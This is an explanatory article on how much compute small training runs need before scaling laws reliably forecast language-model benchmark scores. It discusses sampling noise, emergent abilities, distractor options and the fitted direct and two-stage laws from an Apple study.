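# How much compute small models need before scaling laws predict benchmark scores reliably, and how to report it

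## Predicting a large model's score from small ones

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements from small training runs, that estimates how well a language model will perform when trained with much more computation. Developers use such laws to plan training runs that cost too much to repeat. The forecasts have often been good for loss, the quantity that training reduces, but their record is mixed for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported that benchmark scores can be forecast well, but only if the small runs use more than a certain amount of computation, which differs from test to test.

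### Compute, loss and accuracy

Language models begin by learning to predict text. In this stage, pretraining, a model works through a large body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts each next token, and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and "FLOPs" here means a total, not a speed. A rule of thumb gives the total from two quantities:

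C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. The largest model in the Apple experiments had 17.58 billion parameters and trained on 357.4 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 17.58 × 10⁹ × 357.4 × 10⁹, or about 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs.

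Models trained with the same compute can differ widely in size and amount of training data. Two of the Apple runs used roughly 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs each. One trained 5.9 billion parameters on 59.9 billion tokens and the other 1.5 billion parameters on 239.7 billion tokens, giving token-to-parameter ratios of about 10 and 160. A formula that takes only compute as its input would predict about the same score for both models, which is why Krajewski and colleagues held the ratio at 20 for their main law. That ratio is close to the one Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 to give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

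Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. If the model gave the token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. For a probability of one tenth it is 2.30, and for a probability of one it is zero.

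Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, and it is hard to interpret without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. Chance is 25% on a test with four options per question and practically zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the model has to produce a number. Krajewski and colleagues rescale multiple-choice scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1. A model that scores 40% on a four-option test then gets (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, which better reflects what it has learned.

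### Fitting a law and testing it

The most widely used law for loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised, has this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A researcher trains a set of small models, records the loss of each, and finds the values of the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that make the formula best match those losses.

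If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the formula simplifies so that the avoidable loss, L − E, is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β) (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments*). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss. Suppose this loss is 1.00 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 0.80 at 10²⁰. The law then predicts 0.64 at 10²¹ and 0.51 at 10²², so a developer who has trained only the two small models can forecast the loss of a run with 100 times the compute of the larger one.

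Researchers usually test a forecast by holding out the larger runs, because a flexible enough curve can closely fit any set of small runs and still be wrong beyond them. They choose a compute cutoff, fit the curve only to runs below it, and compare the curve's predictions with the actual results of the larger runs. Lourie and colleagues did a similar split by model size. They fitted on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used those with 67 to 134 million for validation, and kept those with 268 million for the final test.

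A forecast's reliability depends heavily on the extrapolation ratio, which is the compute of the model being predicted divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. This ratio goes up to 6.7 in the Apple paper's main test. It was about 300 when the team behind Delphi, an open series of models from the Marin project, forecast the loss of its largest run. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a test that keeps one target model fixed, repeats the fit with a series of compute caps, and records the error at the target each time. On the benchmark tested, errors fell as larger runs entered the fit and then levelled off. With either one or 100 attempts per problem, forecasts were reliable only when the extrapolation ratio was roughly 100 or less.

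Two measures of error are common in this literature, mean absolute error (MAE) and mean relative error (MRE). Suppose a law predicts 45% for a model that scores 50%, and 84% for one that scores 80%. The absolute errors are 0.05 and 0.04, so the MAE is 0.045. The relative errors, which are the absolute errors divided by the true scores, are 10% and 5%, so the MRE is 7.5%.

Any limit stated as a relative error is much stricter on tests where models still do poorly. Missing by two points is a relative error of 2.5% when the true score is 80%, but 20% when it is 10%. In the Apple results, an average miss of about 1.5 points on LBPP, a difficult programming test, gives an MRE of 13.4%, while a slightly larger average miss of 1.9 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, gives an MRE of only 2.4%.

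### Why developers want these forecasts, and why loss is easier

A developer must choose the data, architecture and training settings before a large run starts, and usually gets one try. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), describes how researchers extrapolate these choices from smaller runs, and warns that differences in the equation, training setup or fitting method can change the conclusion. According to Lourie and colleagues, experiments now cost more in total than the final training run, so a lab that could trust smaller ones would save on its largest expense.

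*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasts of accuracy would also help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. A forecast of loss is not enough for this because, as the paper notes, lower loss does not reliably bring better performance on a task. Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about loss and rely on earlier work in which models with the same loss had the same capabilities, provided that the pretraining data stayed the same. Even if that always holds, it means only that two models at a given loss will be alike. Developers and safety teams want to know what a model can do at a loss nobody has reached yet, and that remains unknown.

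The Delphi models show that a large model's loss can be much easier to forecast than its benchmark score. According to the model card for one of them, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast in advance for the loss of its largest model, a run of 10²³ FLOPs, and came within 0.2%. The largest model scores 25.9% on GSM8K. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard accuracy curve to Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, it predicted a score 13 percentage points too low, an error of half the true score. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of the largest model's compute, reduced the error to 12 points.

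Loss is more predictable than accuracy partly because it reflects every small improvement. If a model raises the probability of a correct token from 0.001 to 0.01, its loss on that token drops by 2.3, but the model will still almost never produce the token and its accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, because the right option must be more probable than all of them. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer et al. (2025) studied how the probabilities of right and wrong options change together as compute grows, and used this to explain why loss is more predictable.

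Small models often produce no usable trend. marin-community warns that accuracy in the Delphi series stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. A task's signal floor is the compute below which scores can't be told from chance. For the Delphi models, the floor on GSM8K is about 10²² FLOPs, so most of the series can't help fit an ordinary accuracy curve.

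Loss has no such floor, but forecasting it takes more care than people often assume. Lourie and colleagues found a usable loss law in models as small as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor, but only after a long search for good training settings. They saw no law with 4 combinations of settings per model size, got an imprecise one with 64, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

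### The proposal to declare a threshold

Krajewski and colleagues write that, for benchmark forecasts, "Reliable extrapolation appears only after task-specific FLOPs thresholds" and that below these thresholds "fits can be brittle" (limitations and future work, "Scale Thresholds"). They say future studies "should declare the threshold used and report success probabilities vs. that threshold".

The recommendation takes up two sentences in a list of six items, and one appendix supports it. In that appendix, the Apple group counts a prediction as a success if its mean relative error is below 10%, then varies the cutoff and estimates how the probability of success changes. The paper's main result is that a simple formula can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. When Krajewski and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in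 2026, their abstract described that formula but didn't mention thresholds. The recommendation therefore came from a check on how sensitive the fits were, and it isn't a settled standard.

The request also uses "threshold" in two senses. In the first sentence, a threshold is a property of the task that a researcher has to discover. In the second, "the threshold used" more naturally means the cutoff, which a researcher chooses. The two need separate names. A *cutoff* is where a particular study divides its runs. The *reliability threshold* is the lowest cutoff at which predictions meet a stated error limit with a stated probability. If a study reports a cutoff of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, readers know where the fit ended, but not whether that was far enough for the benchmark at hand. They could judge that from the probability of success at that cutoff, which is why the second half of the request asks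 for it.

The definition doesn't specify the error limit or the probability, and a reliability threshold is meaningless without both. For example, the largest Delphi model scores 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast that misses this score by three points has a relative error close to 12%, so it would count as a failure under Apple's 10% limit.

A reliability threshold applies to the small runs behind a forecast and changes with the benchmark. It is unrelated to the compute thresholds in AI law, which are fixed numbers used to decide whether a model that a company has trained or plans to train is subject to regulation. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the legal thresholds as 10²⁵ FLOPs for the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ for a 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked.

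## Why predictions from very small models fail

The benchmark scores of very small models contain little information, and extrapolation magnifies the errors they introduce into a fit. Forecasts from models trained with less than some amount of compute would therefore fail even if every ability improved smoothly with scale. Researchers disagree about whether forecasts also fail because models acquire some abilities abruptly, with no sign of them in smaller runs.

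### Scores near chance

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so a score only estimates the share that a model would get right on an endless supply of similar ones. If that true share is p and the benchmark has n questions, the typical gap between the score and the true share is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

HumanEval, a widely used programming test, has 164 problems, and GSM8K has 1,319. For a small model with a true solve rate of 2%, the standard error on HumanEval is √(0.02 × 0.98/164) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points, which is more than half the score. On GSM8K it is 0.4 points, about a fifth of the score.

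| True share correct | Standard error on HumanEval | As a share of the score | Standard error on GSM8K | As a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 points | 78% | 0.3 points | 27% |
| 2% | 1.1 points | 55% | 0.4 points | 19% |
| 5% | 1.7 points | 34% | 0.6 points | 12% |
| 10% | 2.3 points | 23% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| 50% | 3.9 points | 8% | 1.4 points | 3% |

Sampling error is larger relative to the score when the score is low, even though it is largest in percentage points at 50%. A model that scores 2% on HumanEval has solved about three problems, so one more lucky answer would raise its score by a third. A model must score about 7% on GSM8K, or about 38% on HumanEval, before the standard error falls to a tenth of its score. A model with a true accuracy of 1% has roughly a one in five chance of solving none of the HumanEval problems, and a scaling law fitted to the logarithm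 of accuracy cannot use a score of zero.

Near chance, multiple-choice scores are noisier than scores on tests where guessing scores zero, because lucky guesses add noise. A model with a true accuracy of 27% on 1,000 four-option questions is 2 points above chance, with a standard error of 1.4 points. On a test of the same length where guessing scores zero, a model with a true accuracy of 2% has the same advantage over guessing, but the standard error is only 0.4 points.

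These errors help to set the signal floor. If a score must exceed chance by two standard errors to count as signal, a score on a four-option test must exceed chance by 6.8 points with 164 questions, 2.7 points with 1,000 and 0.9 points with 10,000. A longer test therefore lowers the floor without any change in the models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed this with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. With enough extra problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, every model in the family scored above chance, including small ones that had seemed unable to do the task.

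Krajewski and colleagues leave out runs that score less than 5 points above chance because they noticed that such scores vary more and disturb the fit. They also measure the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Measuring it matters for low scores because a one-point error in the chance level changes a five-point lead over chance by a fifth.

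Because the filter uses measured scores, it selects for lucky runs. A model with a true score of 4% on HumanEval will pass the filter about one time in five, each time with a measured score of at least 5.5%. These inflated scores at the low end make the fitted curve too flat, so its forecasts are too low.

### Variation between runs and checkpoints

Benchmark scores would vary even if the test had unlimited questions. Two training runs of the same model with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the initial parameters and the order of the data) produce different models. Scores also rise and fall between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

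*Signal and Noise* (2025) measured the signal and noise of 30 benchmarks using 465 models of 14 sizes. It defines noise as how much a model's score varies during training, and signal as how widely scores spread across different models. A benchmark's noise correlated strongly with its scaling-law error. Averaging each model's score over several checkpoints improved predictions of large models' scores from small models.

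Averaging checkpoints takes little compute, but it can't remove differences between seeds. All the checkpoints of a run share one seed, so if that run turned out unusually well or badly, their average will too. Researchers can only detect this by repeating the run with different seeds, and few do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that scaling-law studies usually plot a single run at each scale.

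### The lower bend of an S-shaped curve

Accuracy tends to trace an S when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Krajewski and colleagues saw this on ARC-Easy and on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a described situation. Scores rose faster and faster at low compute, then more and more slowly at high compute. Their law for a fixed token-to-parameter ratio reproduces the shape:

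ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α ln C

Q is accuracy, rescaled if necessary so that chance is 0, and C is training compute. The researcher fits the constants A and α for each benchmark (this α is separate from the exponent in the loss law). The formula is a straight line on a doubly logarithmic scale. Converted back to ordinary accuracy, it becomes an S-curve that is steepest at Q = 1/e, or about 37%. If all the small models score below that, every point in the fit lies on the curve's lower bend.

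Score curves that are almost identical at low compute can differ greatly at high compute. For example, if Q is the score and s is proportional to compute, the curve Q = s/(1 + s) levels off at 100% and Q = s/(1 + 2s) levels off at 50%. When s is 0.01, both give a score of about 1%. When s is 0.04, they give 3.8% and 3.7%, and a test would need about 70,000 questions to separate them by two standard errors. With 25 times more compute than at s = 0.04, the scores are 50% and 33%, and with 250 times more they are 91% and 48%.

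The Apple law avoids this ambiguity by assuming a ceiling of 100%. This leaves only two constants to fit, so points on the lower bend are enough to determine the whole curve, but the forecast's accuracy then depends on the assumption. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, which make a perfect score impossible. They offer a version of the law with a lower ceiling, but that ceiling can't be estimated from small models' scores.

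### How a slope error grows

Suppose a fitted curve exactly matches the score of the largest run in the fit, but its slope α is too small by 0.05. At an extrapolation ratio of r, the curve then overestimates −ln Q by a factor of r^0.05. If the large model's true score is 0.50, the correct value of −ln Q is 0.693.

At a ratio of 6.3, the factor is 1.096. The law gives −ln Q = 0.760 and predicts a score of 0.468, a relative error of about 6.5%. At a ratio of 100, the factor is 1.259, the predicted score is 0.418 and the relative error is about 16%. The error passes 10% at a ratio of about 17, so the same fit would count as a success over the range of Apple's main test but as a failure for a developer planning a run with 100 times the compute.

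The same slope error causes a larger percentage error when the true score is low. At a ratio of 6.3, the forecast for a model with a true score of 0.10 is 0.080, which is 20% too low, while the forecast for a model with a true score of 0.80 is 0.783, which is 2% too low.

Sampling error alone can easily produce a slope error of 0.05. For HumanEval scores between 2% and 50%, the sampling error is between 0.10 and 0.14 on the doubly logarithmic scale. Ten runs spread evenly over a tenfold range of compute, with independent errors of 0.12, give a slope with a standard error of about 0.05. Spreading the runs over a hundredfold range halves that standard error. Dropping the smallest runs therefore makes the slope estimate less precise, because it shortens the range. Adding larger runs lengthens the range and brings the fit closer to the model being predicted.

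Some errors come from the fitting method rather than noise. Simulation is useful for finding them because the researcher chooses the true curve and can check whether the method recovers it. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes a toy simulation in a discussion of how tricky these fits are in practice. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) tests one of the most widely used methods for planning large runs. For each of several compute budgets, the method trains models of different sizes and fits a parabola to their losses to find the best size. It gave biased answers even on artificial data without noise.

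This happens because the true loss curve is not a parabola. Open Athena's companion article, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, shows that the method gets the exponents right but the intercepts wrong when loss falls at different rates with model size and with data. More questions or seeds would not correct this. Because of this bias, applying the method to published data for Meta's Llama 3 leads to a model with too few parameters, an error that Czech and colleagues equate to 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million.

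Their result concerns loss, but a curve for accuracy can also have the wrong shape. Readers often can't check for this. Of the 51 scaling-law papers Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 describe how the researchers fitted their curves.

### Abrupt gains and the choice of metric

All of this assumes that small models are making progress that a good enough test could detect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argues that for some abilities they are not. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, better measurement will not lower the compute threshold for some tasks, because the threshold is a property of the task itself.

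Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo trace most of these jumps to the metric. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of L tokens, and a grader accepts it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is p^L. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, accuracy on a one-token answer rises just as steadily. Accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from 0.1% to 35%, with most of the increase coming at the end.

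"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared two ways of scoring the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. On answers of four or five digits, performance improved abruptly with model size under exact match, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement under edit distance, which counts how many symbols are wrong. The paper also reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

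In the toy model, accuracy Q is p^L, so −ln Q is L times the loss per token. If that loss falls towards zero as a power of compute, accuracy follows the Apple law exactly, with A proportional to the length of the answer. With α at 0.3, an answer five times as long would need about 200 times the compute for the same accuracy. The match is only suggestive, because Krajewski and colleagues say they cannot explain why their formula works, and real tokens are not independent.

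On this view, the threshold comes from the scoring rule, so a researcher can move it without changing the models, for example by allowing more attempts per problem. If a model solves each problem with probability 0.2% per try, it scores 0.2% with one attempt, but about 18% if a problem counts as solved when any of 100 attempts succeeds. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* fits GSM8K results for Pythia, an open series of models, with a formula whose constants all depend on the number of attempts, so the same models on the same problems follow a different curve for each number of attempts allowed.

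Forecasting a smooth metric, such as the number of wrong symbols, tells a developer little about whether a model's code will run. Converting that forecast to exact accuracy requires an assumption about how errors cluster, and the assumption that they are independent is false, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge.

### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the wrong options make accuracy hard to predict. The answer is often a single letter or a short phrase, so its length can't explain much of the difficulty. Schaeffer et al. traced the calculation of accuracy step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log probability of the correct option among everything the model could produce. It then rescales the probabilities so that those of the listed options add up to 1, and finally awards a point if the correct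 option has the highest probability.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the last step weakened the relationship further.

Schaeffer et al. give an example of a multiple-choice question with four options, where a model assigns the correct one a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the other three share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has all of it. Across real questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

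They argue that these shifts do not cancel out when averaged over a whole benchmark. The Apple results suggest that the prediction error can still be small when extrapolating a short distance. In the main test, the law's predictions of ARC-Challenge accuracy were off by 0.7 points on average, a relative error of 1.3%. Average accuracy can evidently follow a regular trend even when results on single questions are quite irregular, at least once models are well above chance.

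The threshold therefore depends on both the scoring method and the task, because each test has its own wrong options. Replacing accuracy with a smoother score is not enough to restore predictability. Schaeffer et al. tried the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, but it failed because it also depends on the wrong options. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

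### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that some thresholds are real but depend on pretraining loss rather than model size or compute. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval), models of every size stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

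RACE, a reading test, has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, yet its scores improved from the start, so the metric can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is simply harder, since it requires outside knowledge, while RACE includes the article that contains the answer.

Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both showed a turn near the same loss. The Brier score had been improving before the turn as well, but Du and colleagues reply that this need not mean progress on the task. For example, a model that puts all its confidence in a random one of four options has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model scores much better even though it is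 no better at identifying the correct answer.

Still, this evidence doesn't rule out that models improve gradually while their scores stay flat. Du and colleagues made the continuous comparison only for the two exam collections, and the Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A researcher with access to the underlying probabilities, which improved smoothly in the Delphi models, may be able to forecast from runs below the point where accuracy starts to improve.

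If the loss account is right, each task has its own loss threshold, but the FLOPs needed to reach it depend on the combination of model size and data. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used, so another developer can't copy it. Krajewski and colleagues allow for both possibilities when they write that predictability emerges beyond "a task and metric specific scale threshold".

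### Abrupt gains that differ by seed

More recent work challenges an assumption behind much of this dispute, that models of the same size trained in the same way will have similar abilities. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and models that had largely failed.

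As model size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen a sudden gain at a size that depended on the seeds, though with some seeds the scores rose almost in a straight line.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, so exact-match scoring did not cause them. They also found a minimum size, three layers deep or two attention heads wide, below which no model succeeded. This limit is a property of the task for that type of model. It was well below the size at which most seeds succeeded, so single runs would have overestimated it.

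Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba with about half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random values for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10%, some scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A model with three times as many parameters consistently reached 25% with the 10% mixture.

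The models that scored near zero did worse than random guessing because they failed to produce a valid answer letter. Ranking the four options by probability would have guaranteed a valid choice, so part of the gap comes from the scoring method. But the split was also statistically clear in the loss on the answers. It did not appear in the ordinary training loss, so a developer who watched only that loss would not have known which kind of model a run had produced.

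*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds similar behaviour during ordinary pretraining, using Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random initialisations per size. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at times that varied at random. The jumps came when a model learned attention patterns that the task depends on. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. This gives a cause for the jumps, although even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

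*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, takes a similar position. Continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but others remain, with runs from different random seeds splitting into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. The threshold for these remaining jumps depends on the task and the training process, but it is not a single number. The probability that a run succeeds changes with scale.

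A forecast then has to give both the probability that the large run acquires the ability and the score it will get if it does. Suppose 80% of runs at the target size would score 60% and the rest would score zero. The average is 48%, and a law fitted to averages might predict it perfectly. But the developer will train only one model, and the forecast will miss Apple's 10% limit whether or not that model acquires the ability. If it does, the forecast has a relative error of 20%, and if it doesn't, the forecast is 48 points too high.

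## Formulas that turn compute into a predicted score

A scaling law can predict a benchmark score directly from training compute, or it can predict a loss first and then convert that loss into a score. The choice affects how much compute small models need for reliable predictions, because a formula that makes poor use of small runs will need larger ones. Krajewski and colleagues tried two formulas of each kind and concluded that the direct ones forecast better. An earlier study of OLMo 2, an open series of models from the Allen Institute for AI, concluded the opposite.

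### Two direct laws

The simpler direct law is a power law for the logarithm of accuracy:

−ln Q = A/C^α

This is the previous section's S-curve in another form, where Q is accuracy and C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^−α, which is about one half when α is 0.3. A model that scores 25% would then reach 50% with ten times the compute, 71% with a hundred times and 84% with a thousand times.

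For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues fit the law to chance-corrected scores, so anyone using it has to convert the forecast back to raw accuracy. If chance is 25% and the law predicts a corrected score of 0.50, the predicted accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.50, or 62.5%.

The constants in the Apple paper don't work as labelled. For ARC-Easy, its table lists A as 0.8320 and α as 8.4951, but with those values the equation would predict a perfect score for every model in the experiment. The numbers reproduce the reported results on all twelve benchmarks if the first column holds e^−α and the second holds ln A. On that reading, α for ARC-Easy is 0.184, A is about 4,900, and the law predicts a score of about 79% for the largest model. Anyone reusing the constants should first check this reading against the Apple team's released code.

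The other direct law is the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023 for many kinds of performance measure:

Q = a + b C^(−c₀) (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

This formula joins two power laws with a smooth bend. When compute is far below d, the large bracket is close to 1 and the distance between Q and a changes as C^(−c₀). When compute is far above d, the bracket adds a further factor of C^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how gradual the bend is, and a is normally the score at which the curve levels off. The formula has six constants, while the power law has two. It can therefore fit more shapes, including a curve that levels off below 100%, but all six constants have to be estimated from the small runs.

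### Two laws that go through a loss

A two-stage law starts from the observation that loss is easier to forecast than accuracy. The first stage fits a power law that predicts a loss L, usually the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. The second stage converts L into accuracy, with either a straight line or a logistic curve:

Acc = a + bL

Acc = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Unlike the logistic curve, a straight line doesn't flatten near chance or near a perfect score, so it can only hold over a limited range of losses. L₀ is the loss at the logistic curve's midpoint, k sets its steepness, and a and b set its height and position.

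Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss lets a researcher check each stage separately and see which one failed. The second stage can also use far more data than a law that predicts accuracy directly from compute, because every checkpoint saved during training supplies a loss and an accuracy.

### The Apple experiment

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, covering 48 compute budgets and five token-to-parameter ratios, with models of up to 17.6 billion parameters. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. For the main test, they fitted both direct laws to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs with about 20 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the scores of runs at the same ratio that used up to 6.7 times more compute. Ten of the listed runs at this ratio are above the cutoff, and three of those have the same model size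 and amount of data, so every error below is an average over few runs.

| Benchmark | Power law, MAE (points) | Power law, MRE | Broken law, MAE (points) | Broken law, MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% | 5.6 | 7.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% | 1.6 | 2.9% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1.5 | 1.9% | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% | 1.7 | 2.2% |
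| Winogrande (ambiguous references) | 1.2 | 1.6% | 3.6 | 4.9% |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 7.3% | 0.3 | 1.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2.6 | 6.2% | 4.2 | 10.1% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.6 | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% | 8.1 | 13.9% |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% | 2.9 | 8.3% |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.7 | 6.7% |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.72% | 2.5 | 4.96% |

Each law has the lower relative error on six of the twelve benchmarks, so on this evidence they are about equally accurate. The power law is much easier to fit because ordinary least squares gives its two constants directly, while the broken law needs a search from many starting points. When the team fitted the broken law to all of its runs, some of the constants came out odd. The curve for GSM8K levels off at an impossible 152%, and for eleven of the benchmarks the bend is at 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs or higher, about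 seven times the compute of the largest model. A curve with such constants can still fit the data closely, but it is a poor basis for extrapolating far beyond the data.

Relative errors make the predictions for multiple-choice tests look more accurate than they are. Krajewski and colleagues divide the error by the ordinary score, which includes the points a model would earn by guessing. On PIQA, a test with two options per question, the power law's average error is 1.9% of the ordinary score but about 5% of the chance-corrected score. Guessing earns no points on GSM8K and the programming tests, so it doesn't lower their relative errors.

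The way a researcher fits the curve can also decide whether a benchmark counts as a success. The Apple team tried a version of the power law with a ceiling below 100%:

−ln Q = A/C^α + E

The maximum possible score is then e^−E. This version reduced the average relative error on the twelve benchmarks to about 3.2%. The fitted maximum scores were plausible for PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA (between 90% and 95%), but the team considered those for Winogrande (78%) and WebQS (51%) unlikely to be correct.

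On the other seven benchmarks, the fitted ceiling stayed at 100%, which makes the formula identical to the original, but the errors still changed. The error fell from 13.4% to 6.2% on LBPP and rose from 9.7% to 11.0% on GSM8K. The difference must come from the fitting, where the team had switched from least squares to a method that gives outliers less weight. Under Apple's 10% limit, this switch would change LBPP from a failure to a success and GSM8K from a success to a failure.

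To cover other token-to-parameter ratios, Krajewski and colleagues replace compute with the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They held out every run above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and every run with a ratio of 160, the highest in the experiment. The average relative error on those runs was 6.4%. Another extension adds the number of attempts k that a model gets at each programming problem:

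ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts vary with compute. On HumanEval, the relative error on held-out results was 7.9%.

### Direct and two-stage laws on the same runs

For the comparison with two-stage laws, the Apple team used the loss on the correct answers as the intermediate step and kept the cutoff at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. In the table below, R² measures how closely each law matched the runs it was fitted to, where 1 is a perfect match.

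| Law | Mean MRE | Standard deviation across benchmarks | MAE (points) | R² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.96% | 1.20 | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Broken law | 2.71% | 2.57 | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, linear | 6.67% | 6.96 | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 6.35% | 3.28 | 4.7 | 0.974 |

These figures can't be averages over all twelve benchmarks, although the paper describes them that way, because the power law's average error over all twelve is 4.72%. The means and standard deviations for both direct laws match those of the first five rows of the earlier table (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), which are all multiple-choice tests on which the direct laws do well. On the other seven benchmarks, the power law's average error is 6.7%, about as high as the two-stage laws' error on the easier five. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the laws perform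 on mathematics or programming, where forecasts are hardest.

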